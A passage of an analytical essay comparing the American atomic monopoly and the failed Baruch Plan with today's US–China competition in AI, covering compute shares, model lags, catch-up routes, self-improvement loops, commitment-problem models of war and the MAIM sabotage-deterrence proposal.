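Under the sequence of stages Baruch proposed, the Soviet Union would have opened its mines and factories to foreigners while America still had the bomb. The American air force knew little about the Soviet interior, so an honest survey would also have identified targets for it. Zaidi and Dafoe describe the stages as a "hidden U.S. veto". The United States would have given up little at first and could have abandoned the process halfway, but the Soviet Union could not have taken back what it had revealed. Even if every stage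 had succeeded, American scientists would still have known how to build a bomb, while the Soviets would have had to stop before learning how.

Under the sequence Gromyko proposed, the United States would have destroyed its bombs before anyone could check whether the Soviet Union was secretly making some. American troops were also leaving Europe while a large Soviet army remained, so the United States would have given up its means of countering that army in return for a Soviet promise not to build bombs.

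Overlapping steps might have reduced the risk to both sides. In December 1945 the State Department had accepted a plan in which one stage could begin before the previous one ended. In October 1948 the Soviet Union offered to bring a ban and a control treaty into force at the same time, but the two sides still disagreed about what inspectors could do. That November, a directive to the Soviet delegation dismissed quotas on atomic production as useless unless a ban came first, according to a summary in the University of Maryland Digital Archive's *Baruch Plan for International Control of Atomic Energy*.

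### The vote of December 1946

By then, probably neither government wanted an agreement. Walter Bedell Smith, the American ambassador in Moscow, called Gromyko's proposal "thoroughly disingenuous" and thought it was meant to distract from the question of inspection (*The Ambassador in the Soviet Union (Smith) to the Secretary of State*, 1946). Zaidi and Dafoe write that Truman's administration had also given up hope by mid-1946 and was negotiating for propaganda purposes.

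Soviet records show that Moscow, too, calculated and adjusted its position. In the Wilson Center's *The Soviet Union and the Baruch Plan*, the historian David Holloway writes that a Soviet scientific adviser complained in October 1946 that his side looked as if it opposed verification altogether. In November Stalin approved a Soviet proposal for permanent inspection bodies within the Security Council system, where the Soviet Union had a veto. His foreign minister, Vyacheslav Molotov, had meanwhile condemned Baruch's plan at the UN as a way to keep the American monopoly, and warned that the other side might get atomic bombs of its own, "and perhaps something else".

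On 30 December the UN commission approved a report containing Baruch's proposals by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining (Kihss, *U.N. Commission Adopts Baruch Atom Plan, 10-0*, 1946). The report then went to the Security Council, where the Soviet Union could block it. According to OSTI, the plan was dead by early 1947, though token debate continued into 1948.

A fairer sequence of steps would probably not have saved the Baruch Plan. Stalin had ordered a crash programme to build the bomb in August 1945, ten months before Baruch presented it. Some forty years later, Gromyko said that Stalin would never have given up his bomb and well understood that Truman would not give up his.

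### How the monopoly ended

On 29 August 1949 the Soviet Union tested its first atomic bomb in Kazakhstan. Its design was close to that of the bomb the United States dropped on Nagasaki. Klaus Fuchs, a German-born physicist who worked at Los Alamos, had described the American design to Soviet agents in 1945.

Spies could not have done this alone. Igor Kurchatov, the scientific head of the Soviet project, drew up the requests for technical information and, according to the Wilson Center, was the only person able to judge the answers until August 1945. The Soviets also needed uranium, which they mined in East Germany and Czechoslovakia as well as at home, and industrial reactors to turn it into plutonium. Holloway estimates that they could have built a bomb by 1951 or 1952 without espionage. This is plausible, since in 1951 they tested a lighter and more powerful bomb of their own design. Espionage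 therefore shortened the American monopoly, which might otherwise have lasted six or seven years, by perhaps two or three years.

The scientists had forecast the end of the monopoly better than the intelligence services did.

| Who | When | Forecast |
|---|---|---|
| Bush and Conant | September 1944 | American and British lead lasts three or four years at most |
| Franck's group | June 1945 | Others need three or four years to overcome the head start |
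| Stimson | September 1945 | Four to twenty years |
| General Leslie Groves, head of the bomb project | Late 1945 | Up to twenty years |
| Central Intelligence Group, forerunner of the CIA | October 1946 | Between 1950 and 1953 |
| CIA | July 1948 | Mid-1950 at the earliest, most probably mid-1953 |

Groves had tried to buy up the world's uranium for the United States and Britain. The historian Gregg Herken attributes Groves's long forecast for a Soviet bomb to his belief that the Soviet Union had very little good ore. A forecaster who thinks he controls an essential input can easily overestimate how long his rivals will need. The scientists instead estimated how long competent physicists would need if they already knew that a bomb was possible.

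On 20 September 1949, three weeks after the first Soviet atomic test, American analysts repeated their estimate that the Soviet Union would probably have a bomb by mid-1953. An American aircraft over the Pacific had already collected radioactive dust from the explosion, and Truman announced the Soviet test on 23 September.

### What the monopoly bought

For most of those four years the United States had far fewer bombs than the public imagined. According to declassified government figures, it had 9 in mid-1946, 13 in mid-1947 and about 50 in mid-1948. The historian David Alan Rosenberg found that none of them was assembled in 1948. Thirty-nine men needed more than two days to put one together, and only about thirty bombers could carry one. The stockpile passed 100 in 1949, the year the monopoly ended, and had passed 10,000 by 1959.

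The bomb helped little in diplomacy. Secretary of State James Byrnes had expected it to make the Soviets more flexible. Zaidi and Dafoe report that he turned to cooperation in late 1945 after finding that it did not. Communists took control of Czechoslovakia in February 1948. That June, Stalin blocked the roads and railways into West Berlin, deep inside the Soviet zone of Germany, even though only the United States had atomic bombs, about fifty of them.

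During the Soviet blockade of Berlin, Truman sent some sixty B-29 bombers to Britain as a warning, but the ones he sent could not carry atomic bombs. In July 1948 he told his advisers that the bomb was not an ordinary military weapon, because it killed women, children and unarmed people. American and British aircraft supplied the city for almost a year, and Stalin lifted the blockade in May 1949.

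The monopoly did not deter the blockade. It may have helped deter something worse, since Soviet fighters harassed the transport planes but did not set out to shoot them down. Churchill claimed in 1949 that only the American bomb had kept Europe from communism and London from bombardment. His claim is hard to test because historians have found little evidence that Stalin planned to invade Western Europe. Stalin also had other reasons to avoid a new war, with much of his country in ruins.

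Some people wanted the United States to use its monopoly while it lasted. In January 1946 Groves wrote that a "ruthlessly realistic" America would destroy the atomic plants of any country that was not a firm and trusted ally. The British philosopher Bertrand Russell suggested threatening the Soviet Union with war to make it accept international control. Both ideas come close to preventive war, in which a state attacks because it expects its rival to be stronger later.

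American leaders rejected preventive war for moral and practical reasons. Truman called it a weapon of dictators, and NSC-68, a policy paper of April 1950, argued that many Americans would find it repugnant. Such a war might also have failed. In May 1949 a committee of officers under General Hubert Harmon studied a planned attack on seventy Soviet cities. They estimated that it could kill as many as 2.7 million people and reduce Soviet industrial capacity by 30 to 40 per cent, but concluded that it would not by itself make the Soviet Union surrender or stop its army from overrunning parts of Western Europe.

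This record gives some support to people who would trust a democracy with a monopoly. The United States had the bomb to itself for four years and did not attack its main rival. But this offers only limited reassurance, because an attack would probably have failed. Eisenhower's government considered preventive war again when it had more than a thousand bombs and again rejected it, which suggests that weakness was not the only reason for restraint, although by then the Soviet Union could strike back.

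### Does nuclear superiority win crises?

Political scientists have tried to answer this with statistics, and in 2013 two articles in the same issue of *International Organization* reached conflicting conclusions.

Matthew Kroenig studied twenty crises between nuclear-armed states from 1945 to 2001, which he split into 52 observations, one for each state against each opponent. States with more warheads than their opponents were significantly more likely to achieve their basic aims, even after he accounted for conventional military strength. He argues that this is because a nuclear crisis is a contest in taking risks. A state that would suffer less in a nuclear war can accept a slightly higher risk of one, so its opponent tends to back down first.

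Todd Sechser and Matthew Fuhrmann examined more than 200 threats made between 1918 and 2001, in which one state demanded that another change its behaviour or face force. Threats from nuclear states were no more likely to succeed than threats from other states. Sechser and Fuhrmann explain this by separating deterrence, which means persuading an enemy not to act, from compellence, which means making it give something up. A nuclear bomb is poorly suited to taking territory, and a threat to use one over a modest demand is hard to believe because doing so would bring retaliation and badly damage the attacker's reputation.

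The studies measure different things, so both could be right. Kroenig counts a successful defence as a win, while Sechser and Fuhrmann look only at demands for change. Kroenig's sample is small, and a crisis in which the stronger side won appears in it twice, once as a victory and once as a defeat. Sechser and Fuhrmann's method may miss cases in which a nuclear state got what it wanted without making a threat, though they tried to correct for this.

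Sechser and Fuhrmann's work is more relevant to the years of the American monopoly than Kroenig's, because Kroenig's crises all required two nuclear powers and there was only one before August 1949. The events in Berlin and Czechoslovakia fit fairly well with Sechser and Fuhrmann's conclusion, which implies that a state with a nuclear monopoly may be safe from attack and still be unable to make other states obey it.

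### How far the comparison with AI holds

*The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history. Some of the best-supported lessons concern failures. Toby Ord, a philosopher at Oxford, concludes from Soviet espionage that even security as tight as that at Los Alamos would not keep the main ideas secret, and that rival AI teams would stay close behind. A leader that planned to use its lead for safety work would then have very little time for it, which is a problem for the argument that a lead allows more caution.

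Boudreaux and colleagues, also in Hatz's review, argue from the defeat of the Baruch Plan that rivals will not see an AI agreement as fair if it locks in one country's advantage. They add that the later Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty became possible only once both superpowers were vulnerable.

Other scholars compare uranium with AI chips, since both are physical inputs that inspectors can count. Mauricio Baker argues that verifying AI treaties could become no harder than the nuclear verification problems inspectors have already handled, if they focus on chips and governments prepare the methods early. Sastry and colleagues are more cautious because chips are not radioactive, which makes hidden ones harder to find, and because nothing in nuclear history resembles the release of a trained model's weights. Emery-Xu and colleagues have nevertheless revived the Acheson-Lilienthal idea of international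 control.

Zaidi and Dafoe list many differences between early nuclear technology and AI. Governments paid for and controlled early nuclear technology, whereas private companies lead in AI and much of the research is public. Hiroshima had shown what the bomb could do, but the worst dangers of AI are harder to picture and experts dispute them. According to an article in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (2024), the differences are more important than the similarities. Because tens of companies and several countries develop AI, the article recommends working on norms of responsible behaviour rather than trying to restrict the technology tightly.

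Nuclear weapons and AI may also differ in how a country catches up. Horowitz and Kahn argue in *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance* (2025) that a country either has nuclear weapons or doesn't, and that even an old, crude bomb changes how others must treat its owner. They think the value of AI rises continuously with its quality. Zaidi and Dafoe make the related point that more warheads add little once a country can be sure of striking back after an attack, while they see no obvious level at which better AI stops being useful. If they are right, a rival could end a monopoly on AI by building one good model and still be far behind.

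## Whether a lead in AI could become a lasting monopoly

The United States had the atomic bomb to itself for four years. In AI, the best American models are only months ahead of the best Chinese ones, but the American lead in computing power is much larger. To turn either lead into a lasting monopoly, the United States would have to stop rivals from copying its AI, or improve it faster than they could copy it.

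### Who has the computing power

RT printed Alimov's complaint that two states hold 90 per cent of the world's AI capacity, but did not explain what "capacity" meant. At least two older estimates also come to about 90 per cent, but they count different things. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) adds up the performance of known AI computing clusters by country, and attributes about 75 per cent of the total to the United States and 15 per cent to China. The NZ Herald, drawing on data from Oxford University and other research, reports that American and Chinese companies operate more than 90 per cent of the data centres that other organisations use for AI work. The Oxford measure treats an American company's data centre in Frankfurt as American, whereas a count by location would treat it as German. It is unclear whether the UN experts behind Alimov's figure relied on either estimate.

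A newer estimate is lower. In October 2026 Epoch AI, a research group that collects data on the industry, used customs records to trace where AI chips had gone since 2022. Its *Geopolitics of AI* puts 72 per cent of the chips' computing power in the United States and about 10 per cent in China, including the chips China makes itself.

| What the estimate counts | United States | China | Together |
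|---|---|---|---|
| Performance of known AI clusters, by location, May 2025 | 75% | 15% | 90% |
| Computing power of AI chips since 2022, by destination | 72% | 10% | 82% |
| Data centres that others use for AI, by operator | not given | not given | over 90% |

The Chinese figures are the least certain. The Federal Reserve (2026) treats Epoch AI's data on Chinese clusters as a lower bound, partly because so little is known about them. Epoch AI's median estimate is that smuggled chips made up roughly a third of China's computing power at the end of 2025, but its *AI Chip Owners*, which sorts chips by the company that owns them, leaves out smuggled chips. Ownership data also don't show who uses the chips, since OpenAI and Anthropic rent most of theirs and Chinese companies can rent computing power abroad.

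Even if China's true share were 15 per cent rather than 10, the United States would still have almost five times as much. Huawei's AI data centre in Inner Mongolia has about 7 per cent of the capacity of the world's largest, in Tennessee.

A lead in chips could disappear faster than a lead in steelworks or shipyards, because so much of the world's computing power comes from new chips. According to Epoch AI's *AI chips*, the computing power sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. If sales always grew at that rate, chips less than a year old would provide about 60 per cent of all the computing power ever sold, and a country could greatly change its share by buying heavily for two years. China can't easily do this, partly because of American export controls. Epoch AI expects Huawei to produce less than 4 per cent as much AI computing power as Nvidia in 2026. But the Carnegie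 Endowment calls the American lead fragile, because power grids, permits and political opposition increasingly delay new data centres in the United States, while Gulf states offer developers energy and capital.

### Which models lead, and by how much

Epoch AI's Capabilities Index combines many tests of a model into one score. Among models released up to May 2026, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 Pro scored 159, and Google, Anthropic and Meta each had a model that scored between 155 and 157. Among Chinese models, Moonshot's Kimi K2.6 scored 152 and Alibaba's Qwen 3.6 Max scored 150. These scores are rough, and the uncertainty ranges for Kimi K2.6 and GPT-5.5 Pro overlap. No third country is close to the United States or China in resources. Dror Poleg's charts of Epoch AI's data show that the two countries account for nearly all the computing power used to train the frontier models in its database.

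A lag in months is easier to interpret than a gap in points. It is the time between the release of a leading model and the release of the first follower that matches it. For example, Kimi K2.6 came out on 20 April 2026, and Google's Gemini 3 Pro had scored higher five months earlier. Epoch AI estimated in May 2026 that the best open-weight models had trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months since January; its October 2025 estimate was three months.

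In July 2026, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) measured how far open-weight models lag behind the frontier in hacking. It tested models on 70 short tasks, ranging from exercises for a data analyst to problems that need a decade of experience. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* reports that GLM-5.2, from the Chinese company Z.ai, did about as well as American models released four months before it. In a simulated 32-step attack on a company network, which would take a human expert about 20 hours, GLM-5.2 got as far as an Anthropic model almost seven months older. Overall, AISI put the lag at four to seven months, compared with six to ten for most of 2025.

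The lag may have stopped shrinking since then. AISI warned that its result did not predict whether open-weight models would match the unusually large jumps in hacking ability that two American models made in April 2026. Moonshot's next model, Kimi K3, trailed the leading American models by a wide margin at writing software exploits when AISI and its American counterpart, CAISI, tested it, according to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin on cyber*. In October, Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* put the hacking lag of the best open-weight model at the time, Z.ai's GLM-5.3, at six to seven months.

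| Published | Source | What it tests | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | Epoch AI | General capability | 3 months |
| May 2026 | Epoch AI | General capability | 4 months |
| July 2026 | AISI | Hacking | 4 to 7 months |
| September 2026 | Epoch AI | Reasoning about pictures of furniture assembly | about 7 months |
| October 2026 | Epoch AI | Hacking | 6 to 7 months |

The tests in the table differ, so the figures don't establish that the gap has steadily widened. The lags also describe open-weight models rather than China as such, although the leading open-weight models AISI tested were Chinese. The true lag could be longer, since developers may tune their models to well-known public tests. *How far behind are open models* finds that public tests understate the gap by almost a factor of two compared with private ones, but adds that outside hosting services may run the open models badly,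 which would exaggerate the gap on private tests. Release dates can also mislead, because a company can use a model internally for months before anyone outside sees it. Taken together, the measurements suggest that the followers are between four months and a year behind, and that during the year measured they neither caught up nor fell too far behind to compete.

### How followers catch up

A follower benefits first from the falling cost of training. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) cites an estimate that the computing power needed to train a model to a given level falls by two-thirds every year, so a company that waits a year can match last year's model with a third of the computing power. Some followers need even less. Moonshot's Kimi K2.5, from January 2026, scored within two points of GPT-5, which was less than six months older,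 and Epoch AI's estimates imply that training it took about a tenth of the computing power used for GPT-5. Epoch AI calls its GPT-5 figure speculative, but the saving would be large even if that figure were far off.

Published methods are part of the reason rivals can catch up. Google researchers described the transformer, the design behind today's language models, in a public paper in 2017. When OpenAI showed in September 2024 that a model could learn to reason through hard problems at length, it kept the method largely to itself. DeepSeek released a comparable model four months later and published how it had trained it. Knowing that something is possible also saves a follower many failed experiments, as it did for Soviet physicists after Hiroshima.

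Followers can also use distillation, which means sending a leader's model a very large number of questions and training their own model to imitate the answers. In February 2026 Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, another Chinese company, of doing this through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. Anthropic competes with all three, and the number of accounts is weak evidence of how much they learned. Distillation is also limited because a follower can copy only what the leader sells. The Decoder suggests that distillation may be why Kimi K3 did so poorly at the hardest hacking tasks. A leader could make distillation much less useful by keeping its best model for internal use, but it would lose the income from selling that model.

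Researchers who change employers take unpublished knowledge with them. Wu Yonghui joined ByteDance in early 2025 to lead research on its models, after 17 years at Google. A researcher like him knows which of his former employer's ideas failed, and such failures are rarely written down.

Theft is the quickest way for a rival to catch up. In January 2026 a jury in San Francisco convicted a former Google engineer of stealing trade secrets about the company's AI data centres to benefit China. A thief who copied a model's weights would get the leader's current ability almost at once, but wouldn't know how to build the next model.

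All of these methods work better against a leader that publishes, sells and hires widely, as American companies do. The methods have kept the lag short so far, but secrecy could lengthen it.

### How a lead could compound

A lead in AI could become a lasting monopoly if AI starts to improve itself faster than rivals can copy it. The British mathematician I. J. Good argued in 1965 that a machine better than people at every intellectual activity could design better machines, since designing machines is itself an intellectual activity. He thought there would then "unquestionably be an intelligence explosion".

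Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014) argues that whether the first project gains a decisive strategic advantage depends largely on how its lead compares with the time AI takes to go from roughly human ability to far beyond it. If that took a few days, the leader would finish before a rival only a few months behind had begun. If it took decades, several projects would go through the transition at the same time. If it took months or a few years, either outcome would be possible.

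By 2026 AI was doing a noticeable part of AI research. Technical workers told the research organisation METR that it made them 1.4 to 2 times as productive, and Anthropic reported a roughly fourfold gain for its Mythos Preview model. Favaro and Clark, of Anthropic, reported that engineers merged about eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. Cunningham and colleagues, who collect these figures, think they are hard to interpret but show a clear upward trend. Workers judge their own productivity poorly, and the amount of code merged does not measure how many discoveries are made.

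They also ask whether the process is strong enough to keep accelerating without more researchers or chips. Their answer depends on a loop:

1. Better training methods produce a more capable model. Tripling the efficiency of training adds about 7 points on Epoch AI's index.
2. The more capable model makes AI researchers more productive, by some percentage for each point.
3. More productive researchers find better training methods. In the past, efficiency has tripled in a year when research effort also tripled.

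For the loop to sustain itself, the 7 points have to triple research effort, which takes a gain of about 15 per cent per point. Cunningham and colleagues estimate that the gain since the launch of coding agents has been about 9 per cent. At that rate, 7 points multiply research effort by only about 1.8, so each round is weaker than the last and the loop dies out unless companies add people and chips. But the gain per point has been rising, and they don't rule out that it will cross the threshold soon. Their estimate is rough and rests on several numbers that only the AI companies know exactly.

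Good's "unquestionably" was therefore too strong. Even a machine that fully replaced AI researchers might not set off an explosion, because the difficulty of finding good ideas may grow faster than the machine improves. AI may also fail to speed up some parts of the work. Suppose two processes each account for half the cost of training a model. If AI made one of them free, the cost of training would only halve. Progress would then stall until AI could improve the other process as well, a pattern Cunningham and colleagues call a growth spurt.

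Experiments are another bottleneck that favours the United States. By one estimate, OpenAI used a tenth of its research computing power in 2024 for the final training of models and the rest for experiments. If ideas become easy to produce but experiments still need a lot of computing power, the country with the most chips will test the most ideas. There is also some evidence that new methods help most at the largest scale, which only the richest companies can afford.

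A lead in AI can compound through revenue, even without an intelligence explosion. A better model earns more, and its owner can buy more chips to train the next one. This process is slower than an intelligence explosion would be, but it is already happening. China's six leading AI companies earn about a tenth as much from AI as OpenAI and Anthropic do together, according to Epoch AI. Investors and the Chinese government can make up some of the difference.

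### What a four-month lead is worth

Suppose the leader's AI capability doubles every *d* months and the follower is *L* months behind. The leader's capability has doubled *L*/*d* times since it was at the follower's current level, so the leader is ahead by a factor of 2^(*L*/*d*).

| Follower's lag | Doubling every 4 months | Doubling every 2 months | Doubling every month |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 months | 2 | 4 | 16 |
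| 7 months | 3.4 | 11 | 128 |

If the follower lags by four months, the leader is twice as capable as the follower when capability doubles every four months, and sixteen times as capable when it doubles every month. In both cases the follower needs four months to reach the leader's present level. People can therefore agree on the length of a lag but disagree about whether it matters. Someone who expects AI research to speed up sharply has reason to worry about a lag that looks harmless today.

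The formula's biggest simplification is treating the lag as fixed. A follower that enters the same fast period four months later stays four months behind only if it can move at the same speed. If it had a fifth of the chips and experiments were the only bottleneck, it would need twenty months for a step that took the leader four. Distillation and theft would shorten the lag, because a follower that copies can skip most of the experiments.

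It also leaves out the time each round of *recursive self-improvement* takes. A company has to train, test and deploy a better model before its researchers can use it. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) includes this delay in its model of the process. If one round took six months, a leader four months ahead would never be more than one completed round ahead of its follower, however large the gain from each round.

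The formula also doesn't measure how much practical advantage a factor of sixteen would give. A model that can handle tasks sixteen times as long doesn't make an army sixteen times as strong, and some problems, such as finding all the flaws in a given program, limit how much a better model can achieve. If capability itself levelled off, the follower would reach the leader's level four months later and the factor would fall back to one. The leader would have had a large advantage for a few months, and could have made it permanent only by using that time to stop its rivals, for example by sabotaging their data centres.

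### Inventing a technology and spreading it

Jeffrey Ding, a political scientist at George Washington University, doubts that being first matters as much as these calculations suggest. In *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* (2024) he argues that technologies with many uses, such as electricity, change the balance of power when a country spreads them through its whole economy. This takes decades and depends mainly on large numbers of ordinary engineers. Owning the most advanced laboratories or the leading companies in a new industry counts for much less.

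Ding's best example is the period from 1870 to 1914. Germany led the world in chemistry and dominated the new dye industry, but the United States overtook Britain as the leading economy. Ding's explanation is that American firms adopted machine tools and interchangeable parts across many industries, helped by colleges that trained many mechanical engineers. In the 1980s many Americans expected Japan to overtake them because it led in consumer electronics and memory chips. It didn't, Ding argues, because the United States had a much wider base of people who could put computers to use.

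Three or four historical cases can't prove a theory, and America also grew rich for other reasons, including its size and natural resources. But the early evidence on AI fits Ding's account quite well. Cunningham and colleagues cite a 2026 survey of more than 5,000 executives in which nine in ten said AI had made no difference to their firm's productivity or employment over the previous three years. If the best models have had so little effect on most firms, those firms would have done about as well with models four months older.

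In Ding's view, a national monopoly on frontier models would bring less advantage than either Washington or Moscow has feared, which is close to what Putin now says. This wouldn't mean that China is winning, since Ding has argued elsewhere that China is much better at producing new technology than at spreading it. Recorded Future (2025), a security company, also expects the spread of AI to decide which country gains most from it, but finds it unclear whether the United States or China is ahead. By one measure, patents, China leads in many industries.

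Ding's theory is less convincing where a few people with the best system can act alone. A government doesn't need to retrain its workforce to use a model that finds flaws in foreign power grids. Unlike electricity, AI may also be able to help with its own adoption. A factory in 1900 needed engineers to redesign it around electric motors, whereas a capable AI could plan much of its own introduction. To work in a hospital, it would still need access to records and permission from the people who run the hospital, and getting these often causes the delay.

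Some observations would help decide between the two views. If a lead compounds, followers should take more months to match the leader's scores on the same tests as AI takes over more of the research. A steady lag of four to seven months would be evidence against compounding, even if the leader's models kept improving faster. If Ding is right, countries that use slightly older models widely should gain more in productivity than countries that own the best models but use them little. Rapid progress in mathematics and programming with little change in the rest of the economy would be partly consistent with both views, because the leader could gain a military advantage that never appeared in the growth figures.

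AI companies hold the most direct evidence. Cunningham and colleagues would like them to publish how much of their research budget they spend on running AI systems and what share of their technical advances those systems produce. Outsiders have almost no data on this spending, so a government could enter a self-sustaining acceleration, or fall behind in one, some time before anyone outside the companies could measure it.

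## Whether rough parity is safer than one dominant power

If followers stay only a few months behind, the United States and China may be close rivals in AI for years. Opponents of a monopoly think this is safer than one country dominating. The US government takes a similar view of dominance by other countries. Its National Security Strategy of November 2025, as summarised by the Center for Global Security Research (2026) at the Livermore weapons laboratory, states that the United States cannot let any nation become so dominant that it threatens America.

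Parity means rough equality between rivals in a decisive kind of military power. Most of the evidence about it comes from nuclear arms control, where Washington and Moscow spent decades arguing over what equality meant.

### Equal security and mutual vulnerability

By 1969, when the Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT) began, the Soviet Union had caught up with the United States in long-range land-based missiles. Its negotiators asked for "equal security", which by their reckoning required the Soviet Union to have more weapons than the United States. American bombers in Europe could reach Soviet cities, while the Soviet Union had no comparable bases near America, and Britain, France and China had nuclear weapons too. The Americans wanted to count only the two superpowers' long-range weapons.

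SALT I, the agreement of May 1972, froze the number of missile launchers for five years. It left the Soviet Union with about 1,600 land-based launchers and the United States with 1,054, but it did not cover bombers or the number of warheads on each missile, and the United States led in both. Congress still disliked the unequal totals and asked for equal ones in any later treaty. The two governments signed SALT II, which had equal ceilings, in 1979, but the Senate never approved it.

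Richard Nixon and Leonid Brezhnev signed the Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty on the same day they signed SALT I. It allowed each country to defend only two sites, with up to 100 interceptors at each, and a 1974 protocol reduced this to one site. The treaty limited defences because they can make it safer to attack, by protecting the attacker from retaliation.

Suppose two countries have 1,000 missiles each, and a surprise attack by the first would destroy 900 of the second's. The remaining 100 could still devastate the first country, so it holds back. If the first country also had interceptors that could stop 100 missiles, it could strike first and escape retaliation. The second would then need more missiles, or might fire in a crisis before it lost them. The 1972 Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty was meant to prevent this by limiting interceptors, so that both populations stayed vulnerable.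 The Soviet premier, Alexei Kosygin, rejected this reasoning when the American defence secretary explained it to him in 1967, because he thought a government ought to defend its people, but his government accepted it five years later.

George W. Bush withdrew the United States from the ABM Treaty in June 2002, saying the country needed defences against terrorists and hostile states with a few missiles. Putin called this a mistake but said at the time that it did not threaten Russia. He later objected much more strongly, and in March 2018 he presented a set of new weapons, including a nuclear-powered cruise missile, as Russia's answer to the withdrawal.

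The United States has only 44 long-range interceptors in Alaska and California, far too few to stop a full Russian attack. They would matter mainly if an American first strike had already destroyed nearly all of Russia's missiles, which is very unlikely. Russia's more reasonable worry is that no treaty limits how many more interceptors the United States can build.

New START, signed in 2010, limited the United States and Russia to 1,550 deployed strategic warheads each and let them inspect each other's bases. Russia suspended its participation in 2023, and the treaty expired in February 2026. Gulf News' *'No winners in nuclear war'* notes that no agreed successor involves China. *Trump, Xi, Putin agree to peace declaration, pledge nuclear risk talks* (Ozimek, 2026) reports that American officials want China in a new pact because the Pentagon expects China to have 1,000 warheads by the end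 of the decade. China refuses to discuss three-way reductions, arguing that its arsenal is much smaller than the other two countries'.

Parity is also harder to define for three countries than for two, because no distribution of warheads lets each country match the other two combined. If each had 1,000 warheads, each would equal any one rival but would face 2,000 if the other two joined forces.

Similar disputes would arise over parity in AI, with the added difficulty that nobody agrees on what to count. The Soviet Union and the United States could at least count each other's missile silos in satellite photographs. A large AI lead might also upset nuclear parity, for example by helping one country find the other's submarines, and a government that objected to 44 interceptors would certainly object to that.

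### Why a coming monopoly can cause war

In *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995), the political scientist James Fearon asked why states fight when a deal would leave both better off. One of his answers was that a state growing stronger can't credibly promise to be generous later. In *War as a Commitment Problem* (2006), Robert Powell showed that the same problem can explain several kinds of war, if power shifts quickly enough.

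A simple version has two periods and two states, one rising and one declining. In each period they divide a prize worth 1. The rising state proposes a division, and the declining state accepts it or fights. The winner of a war takes the whole prize in that period and any later one. The rising state's chance of winning is *p* in the first period and *p′* in the second. A war in either period reduces the declining state's payoff by *c*. Both states know all these numbers, and promises made in the first period aren't binding in the second.

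1. If the declining state fights now, it can expect 2(1 − *p*) − *c*.
2. If it waits, the rising state will offer it only what it could expect from fighting in the second period, which is (1 − *p′*) − *c*.
3. The most it can get in the first period is the whole prize, 1.
4. Waiting is therefore worth at most 1 + (1 − *p′*) − *c*.
5. The cost *c* appears on both sides and cancels out, so the declining state prefers to fight now if *p′* is greater than 2*p*.

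If the rising state's chance of winning more than doubles, no offer it can make today will prevent war. The table shows two cases in which its chance starts at 0.4.

| Later chance of winning | Value of fighting now | Most that waiting can bring | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 1.2 − *c* | 1.1 − *c* | War |
| 0.7 | 1.2 − *c* | 1.3 − *c* | A bargain exists |

In the first case, the rising state can't avoid war even by giving up the whole prize in the first period. It could promise another 0.2 in the second period, which would leave both states better off than war would, but the declining state knows that by then the rising state could keep at least 0.9 for itself. In the second case, the rising state can avoid war by giving up 0.9 of the prize in the first period.

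The change in power causes the war. If the rising state's chance of winning were 0.9 in both periods, a bargain would always exist, though a very poor one for the weaker state. The model therefore isn't a general argument for parity, because a long-established dominant power can be as peaceful as two equals. The danger comes when a monopoly is approaching and rivals think they can still stop it. Groves and Russell reasoned similarly when they wanted to use the American atomic monopoly before it ended.

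The doubling rule depends on having only two periods. With ten periods, the declining state has more to lose by waiting, and it fights if the rising state's later chance of winning is more than about 1.1 times its present chance. The earlier example, in which that chance rose from 0.4 to 0.7 and the states reached a bargain, would then end in war.

The cost of war has the opposite effect. It cancels out only if the declining state would still be willing to fight in the second period, which in the first case means that *c* is no more than 0.1. If *c* were above 0.2, fighting now would be worth less than 1, and the declining state would do better to take the whole prize today and give in tomorrow. A nuclear war would cost far more than a fifth of what the two countries are disputing. The model is therefore better at explaining wars a government expects to survive than a deliberate nuclear war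 over AI.

A real government would also be unsure of *p′*. Experts disagree about whether a four-month lead will ever matter much. A government might wait because it doubted the lead would grow, or attack because it wrongly believed the lead would grow.

States have often chosen limited strikes or sabotage instead of war. Israel bombed an Iraqi reactor in 1981 and a Syrian one in 2007. The Stuxnet computer worm, discovered in 2010 and widely attributed to the United States and Israel, wrecked about 1,000 of the centrifuges Iran used to enrich uranium. Iran replaced them and later enriched much more uranium.

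### Deterring a bid for dominance with sabotage

*Superintelligence Strategy*, by Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety, former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and AI entrepreneur Alexandr Wang, treats this kind of sabotage as a possible source of stability. They call the idea Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after mutual assured destruction, in which two nuclear powers can each destroy the other even after being attacked.

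*Superintelligence Strategy* argues that a country close to building superintelligence, AI far more capable than people, would give its rivals two reasons for fear. It might use the AI to dominate everyone else, or it might lose control of it, which could be just as bad for its neighbours. A rival could respond by spying, then by secretly corrupting the model's training, then by launching a cyberattack on the data centre's power supply or cooling. As a last resort, it could bomb the data centre. The paper concludes that a country should decide not to bid for dominance, since it can expect to lose its investment to such attacks.

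The war model helps explain why the threat is believable. In the first case, the rising state's chance of winning goes from 0.4 to 0.9. Sabotage that keeps it at 0.4 would be worth 0.5 to the declining state in the second period. The declining state would therefore have good reason to sabotage the project if it expected to lose less than 0.5 by doing so, including from retaliation.

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang say they are describing a situation that may soon exist, not advocating attacks. They want governments to make it safer by agreeing on how far each response would go, building data centres away from cities and letting rivals check what is happening inside.

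Jason Ross Arnold, in *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025), doubts that governments could see a bid for dominance coming. Satellites can spot a missile silo, but a better training method might exist only in a few researchers' notes. Hendrycks and Adam Khoja replied in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (2025). They think spies can learn enough because frontier projects employ many people and use enormous data centres. This is plausible for the big projects of 2026. Spies would find it harder to judge how quickly AI was speeding up a company's research, which outsiders can barely measure even at companies that publish figures.

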